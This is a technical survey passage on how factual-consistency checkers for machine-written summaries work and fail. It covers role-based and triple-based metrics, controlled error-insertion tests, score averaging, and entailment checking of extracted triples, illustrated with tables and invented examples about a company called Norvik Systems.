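*SRLScore*, a role-based metric from 2023, had a Pearson correlation of 0.43 on SummEval, against 0.13 for the version by Fischer and colleagues. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* describes how it works. For every verb, the program fills seven slots: agent, negation, relation, patient (the person or thing acted on), recipient, time and place. It compares each summary tuple with every source tuple, keeps the best match and averages the results:

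score = (1/|F_S|) × Σ_s max_r [ Σᵢ wᵢ × sim(sᵢ, rᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ ]

Here F_S is the set of summary tuples, s is a tuple from the summary, r is one from the source, and wᵢ is the weight of slot i. Both inner sums include only slots filled in the summary.

The gap most likely exists because Fischer and colleagues pooled the phrases for each role across the whole document. Every phrase in the false sentence "Marta Keller bought Norvik Systems in 2019" has a match in its own pool, because somewhere in the Norvik source Keller is an agent, Norvik Systems is acted on, and 2019 is a time. *SRLScore* keeps the phrases of one event together. With exact matching, equal weights and pronouns resolved, the sentence scores 3/4 because the best-matching source tuple has Halden Group as the agent instead of Keller.

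Differences in the tests may also explain some of the gap. *SRLScore* used only the expert ratings in SummEval and reported the best-performing similarity function for each dataset. Fischer and colleagues do not say which of the crowd and expert ratings they used, and their other methods also did poorly on SummEval. They also found that their phrase-similarity measure often gave high scores to unrelated phrases.

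Other tests of *SRLScore* suggest that the matching rule matters more than the extra roles. When the tuples were reduced to agent, relation and patient and matched with the subject-and-relation filter of Goodrich and colleagues, the correlation on SummEval was 0.29. Replacing the filter with the best-match rule raised it to 0.41, and also using all seven slots raised it only to 0.43. *SRLScore* was not significantly better than competing factuality metrics on any of the three datasets tested.

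Averaging over slots also means that a single error lowers the score only slightly. A summary that changed the cricketer Chris Tremlett's name to James Tremlett got 0 from human raters but 0.87 on *SRLScore*. A correct summary that used "resign" where the source had "step down" scored only 0.10. The formula also misses lost negation. In output (e), the negation slot is empty because the summary has no "not", so the formula skips the one slot that differs from the source.

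### What the results can show about current models

The nine FRANK systems are obsolete, and checkers' scores on their summaries are a poor guide to performance on summaries from newer systems. Tang and colleagues found that balanced accuracy on CNN/DailyMail was already about 10 points lower for summaries by BART and its contemporaries than for those by older systems. SummaC-Conv's balanced accuracy fell from 79% to 70%.

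Error rates differ even more between older systems and language models. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined several sets of human annotations, including one of summaries by FRANK's four XSum systems. Annotators had marked 46.6% of the words in those summaries as hallucinated, compared with 3.0% and 15.4% in two sets of summaries by language models. A detector that flagged nearly everything had the best sentence-level score on the XSum systems' summaries, with an average F1 of 0.91, but its F1 was only 0.09 on the language-model set with 3.0% of words marked.

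The types of error have probably changed too. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM questions about documents on the TikTok ban. Of 40 answers, 12 contained hallucinations, but most did not involve invented names or numbers. The models made unsupported claims about a document's purpose or audience, or presented a senator's opinion as fact. Name overlap would miss most such errors. Triple matching could also miss the change to the senator's opinion, since the same subject, relation and object occur in the source. The study is small, covers one topic and used a single annotator.

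Two other studies had similar results. Huang and Lane used GPT-5.4 to sort the errors that a GPT-5-mini detector had missed. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of them to wrong human labels, and most of the rest to overgeneralisation or unsupported detail. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models, and found that factual errors persisted especially in claims that required reasoning or synthesis. However, it checked those claims against outside knowledge, so its result is more about truth than grounding.

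In medical text, the mix of errors still depends on the model and the task. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations in AI-drafted summaries, none of which were negation errors. But *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested small models on reports of stroke treatment and found that 45% of hallucinations named the wrong side for a vessel and 31% named the wrong vessel. FRANK's categories still describe such mistakes well, and *InFi-Check* used those categories in 2026 to construct its test errors.

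The results most likely to hold over time are those that follow from how a method works, such as the finding that name overlap misses errors that involve no new names. The correlations and recall figures depend on the errors in the test set and need to be measured again on current outputs.

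## What happens to the scores when one name, number or negation changes

The annotated summaries in FRANK differ in length, style and number of errors, so it is hard to tell what a checker's score responds to. To avoid this problem, the experimenter can make a controlled edit, changing one thing in a grounded text and checking whether the score falls. The experimenter can also reword the text without changing its meaning, in which case the score should stay the same.

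### Names compared with other words

*GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) inserted up to three errors into human-written summaries, 500 from each of three datasets. Some errors replaced a name or pronoun, and others negated a verb or turned an adjective into its opposite. The table gives average scores for the BBC summaries at the highest error level and for a random unrelated summary. All three metrics compare the summary with the article. FEQA does this by generating questions from the summary and answering them from the article.

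| Metric | Unedited | Names changed | Other words changed | Unrelated summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA | 27.9 | 15.8 | 26.1 | 1.2 |
| BERTScore | 83.8 | 83.2 | 83.3 | 80.1 |
| ROUGE-1 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 5.4 |

Changing names lowered FEQA's score by 12 points, while the other edits lowered it by less than 2. The program found nothing to change in some summaries, so it made an average of 1.6 errors per summary for names and 1.3 for other words. Per error, changing names still lowered the score about five times as much, probably because the answers to FEQA's questions are mostly names and other noun phrases.

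ROUGE-1 rose after the other edits. Negating a verb adds a common word such as "not", which usually appears somewhere in the article, so the overlap can increase even though the edit makes the summary wrong.

### Antonyms, numbers and entailment

None of the metrics in *GO FIGURE* was an entailment checker. In *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) tested three NLI models along with DAE, FEQA and FactCC. In one part of the test, the claims were sentences from the article itself, so all were grounded. Chen and colleagues then made the claims ungrounded by replacing a verb or adjective with its opposite, such as "commence" with "end".

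Accuracy fell sharply after the edits, in one case from 93% to 12%. Most of the checkers hardly responded to the changes and passed nearly the same share of claims as before.

| Checker | Copied sentences passed | Sentences with an antonym passed | Accuracy on edited numbers and dates | Accuracy on edited names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model (BERT) | 76% | 72% | 30% | 38% |
| NLI model (RoBERTa) | 93% | 88% | 23% | 32% |
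| NLI model (ELECTRA) | 80% | 74% | 32% | 39% |
| DAE | 67% | 65% | 39% | 42% |
| FEQA | 81% | 72% | 39% | 46% |
| FactCC | 73% | 65% | 62% | 83% |

Replacing a word with its antonym lowered the pass rate by only 2 to 9 points, apparently because the rest of the sentence still matched the article exactly. The NLI models were also at a disadvantage because their training data included no neutral examples.

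The last two columns show only accuracy because those test sets mix grounded and ungrounded edits. For example, shortening "Isaiah Washington" to "Isaiah" keeps the claim grounded, as does changing "October 2002" to "before May 2003". FactCC did by far the best here, but its training data included swapped names and numbers. The training data did not include antonym swaps, and FactCC wrongly accepted 65% of those as grounded.

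### Single errors written by people

For *BUMP*, annotators edited reference summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles by hand, adding one error to each, which produced 889 pairs of original and altered summaries. They had to add a particular type of error in 693 of the pairs and could choose the type in the rest. The table covers the 693 pairs and shows how often each check gave the altered summary the lower score, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

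| Type of error | DAE | SummaC | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name or noun, taken from the article | 88% | 76% | 62% |
| Wrong name or noun, from elsewhere | 94% | 79% | 59% |
| Wrong action or state, taken from the article | 87% | 61% | 49% |
| Wrong action or state, from elsewhere | 84% | 67% | 61% |
| Wrong time or place, taken from the article | 87% | 74% | 63% |
| Wrong time or place, from elsewhere | 86% | 73% | 59% |
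| Wrong reference | 87% | 47% | 65% |

SummaC detected wrong names better than wrong actions, and did no better than chance on wrong references. It scores each summary sentence separately, so it can't check whether a pronoun fits the sentence before it.

DAE's AUROC on the same pairs was only 0.64, although its scores look strong, and SummaC's was 0.56. Changing one word usually lowers the score, but by less than the normal difference between grounded summaries of two different articles. The AUROC is the more realistic figure because someone checking a real output has no corrected version to compare it with.

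Numbers have no separate row because *BUMP* counts a wrong amount as a wrong noun. In one such pair, the value of a drug haul changed from $105 million to $250 million. The article also mentions 250 kilograms of cocaine, so a check that only looks for matching numbers would miss the error.

*BUMP* does not report swapped roles separately either. The closest evidence is still the PAWS result in *TRUE*, but PAWS compares single sentences rather than testing a claim against a whole document.

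There is even less evidence on hedging. In one pair, an annotator edited a summary to say that a footballer "is considering signing" a new deal, when the original said the deal was signed, and 8 of the 12 metrics gave it a lower score. All 12 did so when "urged" became "discouraged" in the same summary. Errors that require some inference seem even harder to detect. Only 4 metrics gave a lower score to a summary that called an elevator "private" when the article said several businesses shared it.

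### Rewrites that keep the meaning

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) compared checkers' scores for faulty summaries before and after annotators had corrected them with minimal changes. They also had GPT-4 rewrite the summaries in ways that should not affect whether the source supports them, such as paraphrasing or simplifying. A good checker's score should rise after a correction and stay the same after a harmless rewrite. SummaC-Conv's scores did not rise for corrections, and some checkers' scores moved more for harmless rewrites than for corrections. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, was the most reliable of the six methods.

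*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) reports similar tests on long documents, using GPT-4o for the rewriting. The table shows average scores for human-written summaries of court judgments.

| Version of the summary | SummaC-ZS | SummaC-Conv | AlignScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
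| Paraphrased | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Simplified | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Compressed | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Negations added | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Source sentence added | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Paraphrasing alone lowered AlignScore by 0.14 but barely changed the scores of the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, likewise found that five recent checkers were biased against heavily paraphrased outputs, and also against outputs that draw on distant parts of the source.

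MiniCheck's score fell from 0.84 to 0.40 when GPT-4o added negations, and much of that fall may be correct, although Mujahid and colleagues treat it as a serious weakness. The negations were supposed to leave the meaning unchanged, but in a published example GPT-4o turned the statement that certain neural networks learn from observations into the statement that they do not. An NLI model classified 56% of the sentences in the negated legal summaries as contradicting the originals, compared with at most 3% for any other rewrite. If those sentences really had become false, MiniCheck's score should have fallen to about 0.37.

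If so, AlignScore reacted too little. On summaries of science-fiction stories, its score rose from 0.18 to 0.20 after the negations, although the NLI model found contradictions in 68% of the sentences. Nobody checked these rewrites by hand, so the explanation is uncertain. Ramprasad and Wallace also found that MiniCheck gave lower scores to negated rewrites, and their published example does keep its meaning.

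### How averaging hides an error

Scores change little after a single edit partly because they average over the whole output. If an output has 20 names and one is wrong, precision-source is 19/20, or 0.95. Under Nan and colleagues' matching rule, it stays at 1.00 if the wrong name shares a word with a correct one. SummaC's mean stays near 0.9 when one sentence in ten is unsupported. Using the minimum instead would drop the score to nearly 0, but one mistakenly low sentence score would do the same to a grounded output.

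Averaging also rewards padding. Adding a fully supported sentence to a text of n sentences with a mean score of m changes the mean to

(n × m + 1) / (n + 1)

The legal summaries in the table average 4.2 sentences, so adding one copied source sentence should raise SummaC-ZS from 0.38 to about 0.50. It rose to 0.48. For the story summaries, which average 12.5 sentences, the score rose from 0.13 to 0.19, as the formula predicts. AlignScore's results were also close to the formula's predictions, but MiniCheck's were not. Padding a faulty summary doesn't correct its errors, but Ramprasad and Wallace found that for most checkers it could raise the score as much as a real correction did.

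Even a meaningless phrase can raise the score. Adding "The document discusses" to an unsupported claim about water raised MiniCheck's score from 0.005 to 0.49, which is about the average of the original score and a near-perfect one. A similar phrase raised AlignScore's score for another claim from 0.33 to 0.76. Averaging alone can't explain that rise, because even a perfect second score would only bring the mean to 0.67. Ramprasad and Wallace chose striking examples, but such phrases typically added 0.1 to 0.15 to the scores of SummaC-Conv and the trained checkers. GPT-4o-mini was hardly affected.

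The choice between the mean and the minimum determines how many low scores to tolerate. Suppose an output has ten sentences and a checker gives low scores to 80% of ungrounded sentences. The table shows how often the checker would flag the whole output if its mistakes are independent.

| Grounded sentences with a low score | Rule for flagging the output | Output with one ungrounded sentence | Fully grounded output |
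|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | one low score | 87% | 40% |
| 5% | two low scores | 31% | 9% |
| 1% | one low score | 82% | 10% |
| 1% | two low scores | 7% | 0.4% |

Flagging a text only when two sentences score low misses most single errors, and a lenient threshold on the mean has roughly the same effect. Flagging a text for one low score works well only if the checker rarely makes mistakes on grounded sentences, which is probably why the minimum did worse than the mean in SummaC. If a person will read the output anyway, marking the suspicious sentences is better than scoring the whole text. With a 5% error rate, the reader would see on average one wrongly marked sentence in every two ten-sentence outputs.

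### Graded errors and language-model judges

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested whether scores keep falling as errors accumulate. They took 100 questions with known answers and had a language model write five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts changed. In a passage about American independence, 4 July 1776 first becomes 5 August 1776. Later versions also change the year and replace British rule with Spanish rule. The checks compared each version with the known answer, not with a source text.

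Gharsallah and colleagues measured the ranking with Kendall's tau, which is −1 if the score falls at every step. When a language model split the answer into claims and an NLI model checked them, tau was between −0.94 and −0.96. For six open language models that judged the whole answer, tau was between −0.70 and −0.86.

That difference is partly due to the design of the test. The share of correct claims falls at every step, which favors a method that counts claims. A strict grounding check should reject an answer as soon as one date is wrong, but a judge that does this cannot lower its score any further at later steps. The judges also had at most 70 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

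Gharsallah and colleagues report that in FBI, a 2024 test with 2,400 altered answers, language-model judges on average missed the loss of quality in more than half of the cases. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a toolkit for testing judges, also generates longer and shorter versions with the same content, because some judges may reward length.

An LLM judge can also rely on its training data instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia-style articles with a fact deliberately changed. The claim that matched the altered article should have scored higher, but in about 3% of cases the model gave a higher score to the claim that was true in the real world. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported claim higher in only 0.2% of cases. The effect is small on average, but it matters for fiction, reports of recent changes and other sources that differ from the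 training data.

### Edited errors and natural errors

One objection to these tests is that the programs that edit the text can introduce errors that no summariser would make. Chen and colleagues' antonym rule, for instance, turned the White House into the "black house". Goyal and Durrett found that automatic edits produce a different mix of errors from real summarisers, as Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*.

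Checkers' mistakes on natural summaries are different too. Chen and colleagues examined 140 of FactCC's mistakes and attributed only 1.3% to numerical reasoning. The largest group, 31%, were false alarms on sentences that merely left out a detail.

Gabriel and colleagues compared their results on edits with annotations of 250 BBC summaries written by T5, a pretrained model. FEQA, which had reacted strongly to changed names, had a correlation of 0.04 with the annotated errors, whereas a useful metric would have a clearly negative correlation. BERTScore did best, at −0.17. On the edited summaries, most metrics had correlations close to −1, but these came from average scores at just three error levels, so almost any steady decline would give a nearly perfect correlation. ROUGE-1, which had failed on edits to words other than names, also failed on T5's own errors, so failing an edit test is more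 informative than passing one.

Errors written by people are not necessarily closer to natural ones. Most metrics had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.70 on *BUMP*, compared with 0.70 to 0.84 on QAGS-C, a set of machine-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The rankings also differed, with QuestEval among the better metrics on *BUMP* but the worst on QAGS-C, though Q² ranked about the same on both.

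Gharsallah and colleagues had two evaluators compare edits made by the researchers' model with edits made by an expert, and in 82.5% of 80 comparisons neither version was rated better. This supports using a model instead of an expert to write test errors, but the expert was also making errors on purpose.

Tam and colleagues found a closer match between edits and natural errors. They measured how often a language model gave a higher probability-based score to a grounded summary than to an ungrounded one. Some models scored the ungrounded summary higher about as often when it contained FactCC-style edits as when it contained real errors. However, probability is a poor test of grounding. When the ungrounded summary consisted of text copied from the article, the language model BLOOM scored the grounded one higher only 9.6% of the time.

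The most direct evidence comes from a training experiment by Chen and colleagues. They trained one version of FactCC on half of its usual data and another with about 35,000 of their own edits added. The table gives the accuracy of both versions on four sets of machine-written summaries, with and without inserted antonyms.

| Summaries | Antonyms, without extra training | Antonyms, with extra training | Natural, without extra training | Natural, with extra training |
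|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC test set | 9% | 80% | 88.3% | 88.1% |
| QAGS-C | 16% | 80% | 82.7% | 85.3% |
| Sentence-ranking set | 13% | 80% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| XSum | 47% | 81% | 65.4% | 69.9% |

Accuracy on the antonyms rose by 34 to 71 points, while accuracy on the natural summaries changed by −0.2 to +4.4 points. A checker can therefore improve greatly on edited errors but only slightly in ordinary use, especially when it was trained on the same kind of edit that the test contains.

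## Testing extracted triples by entailment: GraphEval and related systems

Triple matching checks an output one fact at a time, but it depends on extracting the same triple from both the output and the source. In a hybrid check, a language model extracts triples from the output only, and an entailment checker decides whether the source text supports each one. The check needs no graph of the source.

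### How GraphEval works

In *GraphEval*, Sansford, Richardson and colleagues (2024) describe a simple version with two stages. First, Claude 2 receives the output and a prompt that divides triple extraction into three steps: list the entities, work out which expressions refer to the same entity, and state the relations between entities. The prompt specifies that entities should be simple, like the subjects of Wikipedia articles. It also instructs the model to include all the information, keep related information in one triple, and discard any triple that makes no sense when read as a sentence.

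The relations can use any wording, as in OpenIE. In the prompt's examples, a basketball player's birthplace and birth date become separate triples, but a comparison stays in one triple: (Italy, had 3.6x times more cases of coronavirus than, China).

In the second stage, an NLI model takes the source as the premise and each triple as a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the triple is unsupported. If the probability exceeds 0.5 for any triple, GraphEval flags the whole output and shows the user which triples failed. The language model never processes the source, which keeps its share of the computation low, but the NLI model has to process the source once for every triple.

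### Three of the Norvik outputs

For output (c), the extractor should return (Norvik Systems, bought, Halden Group). Goodrich and colleagues' filter would drop this triple, but GraphEval gives the NLI model the full source. Halden Group is the buyer there, so a model sensitive to word order should reject the triple.

Output (e) becomes the triple (Keller, stayed on as, chief executive). The source does not go through an extractor, so it keeps the "not" that makes this triple false, and the NLI model can detect the contradiction.

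Extracting triples doesn't make (f) easier to check. If the triple is (Norvik Systems, was sold, eight years after it was founded), the NLI model still has to subtract 2011 from 2019. The extractor could also return only that the company was founded and that it was sold, in which case (f) would pass, but so would a version that said "eighteen years".

### What a triple loses

As in the last example, anything that doesn't fit in a triple's three slots may be lost before the check begins. The table gives four more invented outputs about Norvik Systems, with triples that a careless extractor might produce.

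| Lost | Output | Grounded? | Triple | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Keller did not stay on as chief executive | yes | (Keller, stayed on as, chief executive) | false alarm |
| Time | Halden Group bought Norvik Systems in 2018 | no | (Halden Group, bought, Norvik Systems) | missed error |
| Condition | Halden Group bought Norvik Systems on condition that Keller left | no | (Halden Group, bought, Norvik Systems) | missed error |
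| Attribution | Keller said that Halden Group paid 40 million euros | no | (Halden Group, paid, 40 million euros) | missed error |

An extractor can avoid these losses by putting more words into a slot, as in (Halden Group, bought in 2018, Norvik Systems). But as a triple preserves more of the original sentence, it also resembles that sentence more closely, which leaves less reason to use triples.

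Splitting the information over several triples is risky too. Suppose the source also stated that Halden Group bought another company in 2021. The false claim that it bought Norvik Systems in 2021 could become (Halden Group, bought, Norvik Systems) and (Halden Group, made a purchase in, 2021), and the source entails both. GraphEval's instruction to keep related information together is meant to prevent this.

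Extractors also drop whole claims. For *RefChecker*, a similar system from Amazon, Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) had people check the triples extracted from 30 responses. Claude 2 captured 94.5% of the claims, GPT-4 92.2% and Mixtral, an open model, 85.5%. If extractors drop errors as often as other claims, about one error in 18 never reaches the checker with Claude 2, and about one in seven with Mixtral. If the extractor finds no triples in an output, the output passes by default.

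### Results with three entailment models

Sansford and colleagues tested GraphEval on SummEval, QAGS-C and QAGS-X, a companion to QAGS-C with summaries of BBC articles. They used three NLI models. Vectara's HHEM needs 738 MB of memory, and the other two need about 45 GB each. One of these is a T5 model trained much like the one in *TRUE*, and the other is TrueTeacher, which had further training on summaries labelled by a language model. The table shows balanced accuracy when each model checked the whole output at once and when it checked triples.

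| NLI model | Input | SummEval (1,600) | QAGS-C (235) | QAGS-X (239) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | whole output | 66.0% | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| | triples | 71.5% | 72.2% | 75.2% |
| T5 | whole output | 61.3% | 61.8% | 72.6% |
| | triples | 72.4% | 71.7% | 73.9% |
| TrueTeacher | whole output | 74.9% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| | triples | 79.2% | 78.1% | 79.6% |

Checking triples instead of whole outputs raised balanced accuracy by an average of 7 points on each of SummEval and QAGS-C, but by only half a point on QAGS-X. Sansford and colleagues suggest that length explains the difference. QAGS-X summaries average 18 words, compared with 49 in QAGS-C and 63 in SummEval, so they contain few facts to separate, and extraction may lose some of a short sentence's nuances. The T5 model, which was the weakest on whole outputs, gained the most.

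The paper doesn't report recall and the false-alarm rate separately, so it is unclear how precise the flags would be when few outputs contain errors.

The baseline is also easy to beat, because it gives the NLI model the whole output at once. Splitting texts into sentences had already helped a weak NLI model in Laban and colleagues' tests, so GraphEval's gain could come from splitting the output rather than from using triples.

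### Triples compared with sentences

*Graphing the Truth* (Agrawal, 2025) makes a direct comparison, again using HHEM on SummEval. The sentence methods replaced pronouns with names where possible, and one also included the previous and next sentences. The first two results come from Sansford and colleagues.

| What HHEM judged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole output | 66.0% |
| Triples (GraphEval) | 71.5% |
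| Single sentences | 67.0% |
| Sentences with their neighbours | 70.0% |
| Triples compared with similar triples from the source | 53.0% |

Checking sentences with their neighbours gained 4.0 points, compared with 5.5 for GraphEval, a difference small enough to be chance. The sentence methods took about 30 minutes, while the method in the last row took eight hours. That method also extracted triples from the source and gave the NLI model only the most similar ones. It was barely better than guessing, which Agrawal thinks is partly because it treated every failed extraction as a hallucination. Because it compares triples only with other triples, it also has the earlier problem that the extractor can miss facts in the source.

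*RefChecker* provides stronger evidence in favour of triples. The "reference" in its name is the text that responses are checked against. In two of the system's three test settings, this is the source, either a clean document or retrieved passages. In the third, the models answered without a source, so the check is closer to a test of truth than of grounding. Seven language models wrote 2,100 responses, and annotators labelled about 11,000 triples from them as entailed, contradicted or neutral.

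Hu and colleagues then had seven checkers judge the responses whole or in pieces of different sizes. A response received the worst label given to any of its pieces. The table shows macro-F1 over the three labels for four of the checkers and the average for all seven. The other three use the internal states of Mistral 7B, a small open model.

| Checker | Whole response | Sentences | Short plain-language claims | Triples |
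|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa NLI model | 44.9 | 52.0 | 50.2 | 55.2 |
| AlignScore | 46.1 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
| Claude 2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 34.6 | 41.0 |
| Average of all seven | 47.4 | 52.4 | 47.5 | 55.0 |

On average, triples scored 2.6 points higher than sentences and 7.6 points higher than short plain-language claims. Hu and colleagues attribute the claims' lower score partly to overlap between claims and to poor extraction, so better-written claims might close the gap.

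The test also favours triples because annotators labelled triples extracted by Claude 2, not the responses themselves. They first removed any triples that misrepresented the response. If Claude 2 left out an error, the response could count as fully grounded, and a sentence-level checker that caught the error would lose points. The system's correlations with human judgement have the same problem, because those human scores were also based on Claude 2's triples. The best pairing of commercial models, Claude 2 as extractor and GPT-4 as checker, had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 for clean documents and 0.53 for retrieved passages, compared with 0.40 and 0.46 for the best older method.

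Claude 2 was the only checker that did worse on triples than on sentences. It labelled 1,830 of 2,622 neutral triples as contradicted, apparently because it relied on its own knowledge. This error would not matter in a grounding check, which should flag both neutral and contradicted triples. But Claude 2 also labelled 566 neutral triples (22%) as entailed, which is more serious because a grounding check would then fail to flag them.

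In Tang and colleagues' tests of AlignScore and MiniCheck, splitting sentences into facts changed accuracy only slightly, which also gives little reason to expect a large gain from smaller pieces. Checking a long output in parts clearly helps a weak NLI model, but triples have not been shown to be better than self-contained sentences, though a failed triple shows more exactly where the error is.

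Neither form specifies what to do when retrieved passages disagree. The annotators for *RefChecker* accepted a triple if at least one passage supported it. *Beyond Questions* (2026), an evaluation of language models' knowledge, uses a stricter rule. Its prompt gives a language model up to ten passages and tells it to label a triple as entailed, contradicted or undetermined, and to choose the last label if the passages conflict. A check with this rule would flag a claim that one passage supports and another contradicts.

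### FactAlign: separating distortion from addition

Some checks also try to identify the kind of error. Rashad, Zahran and colleagues (2024), in *FactAlign*, build graphs of both texts with older tools, including a named-entity recogniser and a relation extractor. They keep only triples whose subject and object are both named entities, then convert each triple into an embedding. The score of an output triple depends on its distance from the nearest source triple:

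alignment score = 1 − minᵢ ‖fᵢ − g‖

Here g is the embedding of the output triple and fᵢ is the embedding of source triple i. If the score is below 0.863, FactAlign flags the triple. An NLI model then compares the flagged triple with every source triple. If the highest contradiction score exceeds 0.984, FactAlign classifies the triple as a distortion of the source (an intrinsic error). Otherwise, it classifies the triple as an addition (an extrinsic error).

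Because the NLI model receives only flagged triples, it can't catch errors that the embedding comparison misses. The triple for output (c) contains the same words as the correct one, with the roles swapped, so the two embeddings are probably close and the triple may never reach the NLI model. Output (e) would be excluded even earlier, because "chief executive" is not a named entity.

FactAlign had the highest F1 of the three methods Rashad and colleagues compared on 238 biographies written by GPT-3. But most sentences in this dataset contain errors. *Lie to Me* (Kale and Alfeo, 2025) reports 1,392 hallucinated sentences and 516 accurate ones. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, assuming the test portion has the same mix. SelfCheck compares an output with repeated samples from the same model and uses no source.

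| Method | Checker precision | Checker recall | F1 | Accurate sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 73% | 100% | 0.844 | 100% | 50% |
| SelfCheck | 84.3% | 91.7% | 0.879 | 46% | 73% |
| AlignScore | 80.9% | 98.1% | 0.886 | 62% | 68% |
| FactAlign | 80.5% | 99.2% | 0.889 | 65% | 67% |

FactAlign wrongly flagged about two thirds of the accurate sentences, and its balanced accuracy was the lowest of the three. Its recall of 99.2% is surprising for a method that ignores any triple without two named entities. Rashad and colleagues don't explain how they scored sentences that yielded no triples.

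They report an F1 of 0.825 for classifying the type of error on the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated, but give no baseline and no separate scores for the two classes. Maynez and colleagues labelled any misuse of the article as intrinsic, whereas FactAlign tests for contradiction, so it would tend to misclassify cases like the Sadiq Khan summary.

### Correcting the triples that fail

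GraphCorrect extends GraphEval by using failed triples to correct the output. A language model first receives a failed triple and the source, and writes a corrected triple. A second prompt gives the model the output, the failed triple and its replacement, with an instruction to change only that information. No prompt contains both the full source and the full output, which should discourage the model from adding other material.

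Sansford and colleagues compared this with a single prompt that asked for a corrected summary. They then ran GraphEval again and counted how many of the flagged summaries now passed. The table shows results averaged over the three NLI models. ROUGE-1 measures how much of the original wording remained.

| Dataset | Now passed, single prompt | Now passed, GraphCorrect | ROUGE-1, single prompt | ROUGE-1, GraphCorrect |
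|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 50% | 58% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| QAGS-C | 43% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| QAGS-X | 68% | 69% | 0.65 | 0.81 |

GraphCorrect left more of the text unchanged and passed GraphEval more often on the two datasets with longer summaries. It did not necessarily correct 57% or 58% of the errors, because some of the original flags were false alarms, and rewording a grounded claim until it passes is not a correction. Claude 2 also ran at a temperature of 1, at which its answers vary, so the second extraction could omit a triple that had failed the first time. Sansford and colleagues acknowledge that people should assess the corrections.

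Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for smaller units in *FactSelfCheck*, which compares triples across repeated samples rather than against a source. Telling the corrector which facts were wrong increased factual content by 35.5%, compared with 10.6% for telling it which sentences were wrong.

### When the source is already a graph

Some systems write text from a database or a set of triples, so nothing has to be extracted from the source. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, turned each source triple into a sentence with a template and used a standard NLI model to check entailment in both directions. To find omissions, they took the generated text as the premise and tested whether it entailed each fact separately. To find additions, they took all the facts together as the premise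 and tested whether they entailed the whole text.

In their example, the source has two facts: Blue Spice is a pub, and it is in the riverside area. The generated text reads "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

| Premise | Hypothesis | Probability of entailment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Blue Spice is a pub | 0.04 | omission |
| Generated text | Blue Spice is located in the riverside | 0.97 | stated |
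| Both facts | The generated text | 0.11 | addition |

Only the last row is a grounding check, because a text that leaves out the pub but adds nothing is still grounded. The test for additions also produces only one result for the whole text, because the source lists its own facts but not those in the text. Extracting triples from the text, as GraphEval does, would provide a list of the text's facts.

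Results depended heavily on the templates. Dušek and Kasner wrote eight templates for restaurant descriptions, such as "X is located in the Y", and compared them with one general template, "The [relation] of X is Y". On expert-labelled restaurant descriptions, the checker's precision was 84% with the specific templates and 36% with the general one, counting omissions and additions together. The published scores imply that the specific templates caused false alarms on about 2% of the correct texts and the general template on about 18%. The NLI model also rejected some reasonable rewordings, such as "cheap" for a price range under £20. With the specific templates, accuracy was 98% on the system's outputs but 70% on descriptions written by people, which vary more.

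On WebNLG, a broader dataset based on Wikipedia facts, the checker agreed with crowd workers in just over three quarters of cases. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 of the disagreements and judged their checker to be right in 42.

*KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of what language models know, still tests one fact at a time. One language model turns each graph fact into a sentence, and another judges whether a response states or contradicts it. The judge's prompt requires an exact match for numbers and times.

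In *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning*, Soto Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent (2025) replaced the single verdict on additions with an estimate of the text's precision, the share of its information that is in the graph. Their model also estimates the text's recall, the share of the graph's information that is in the text.

To train the model, they kept each text fixed and added, removed or altered triples in its graph. For example, "Alice is an American writer", paired with a graph that contains only her occupation, has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. They used machine translation to extend the data to Irish, Maltese, Russian, Welsh and Xhosa, for a total of 1.77 million examples.

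The extra training greatly improved the results. In one test, the model had to pick the right text for a graph from 100 candidates, and the right graph for a text. Versions trained for a single language succeeded in 100% of English and Welsh cases and 91% of Irish cases. A multilingual NLI model without this training, used in the way Dušek and Kasner had proposed, succeeded in 79% of English cases, 60% of Welsh and 49% of Irish.

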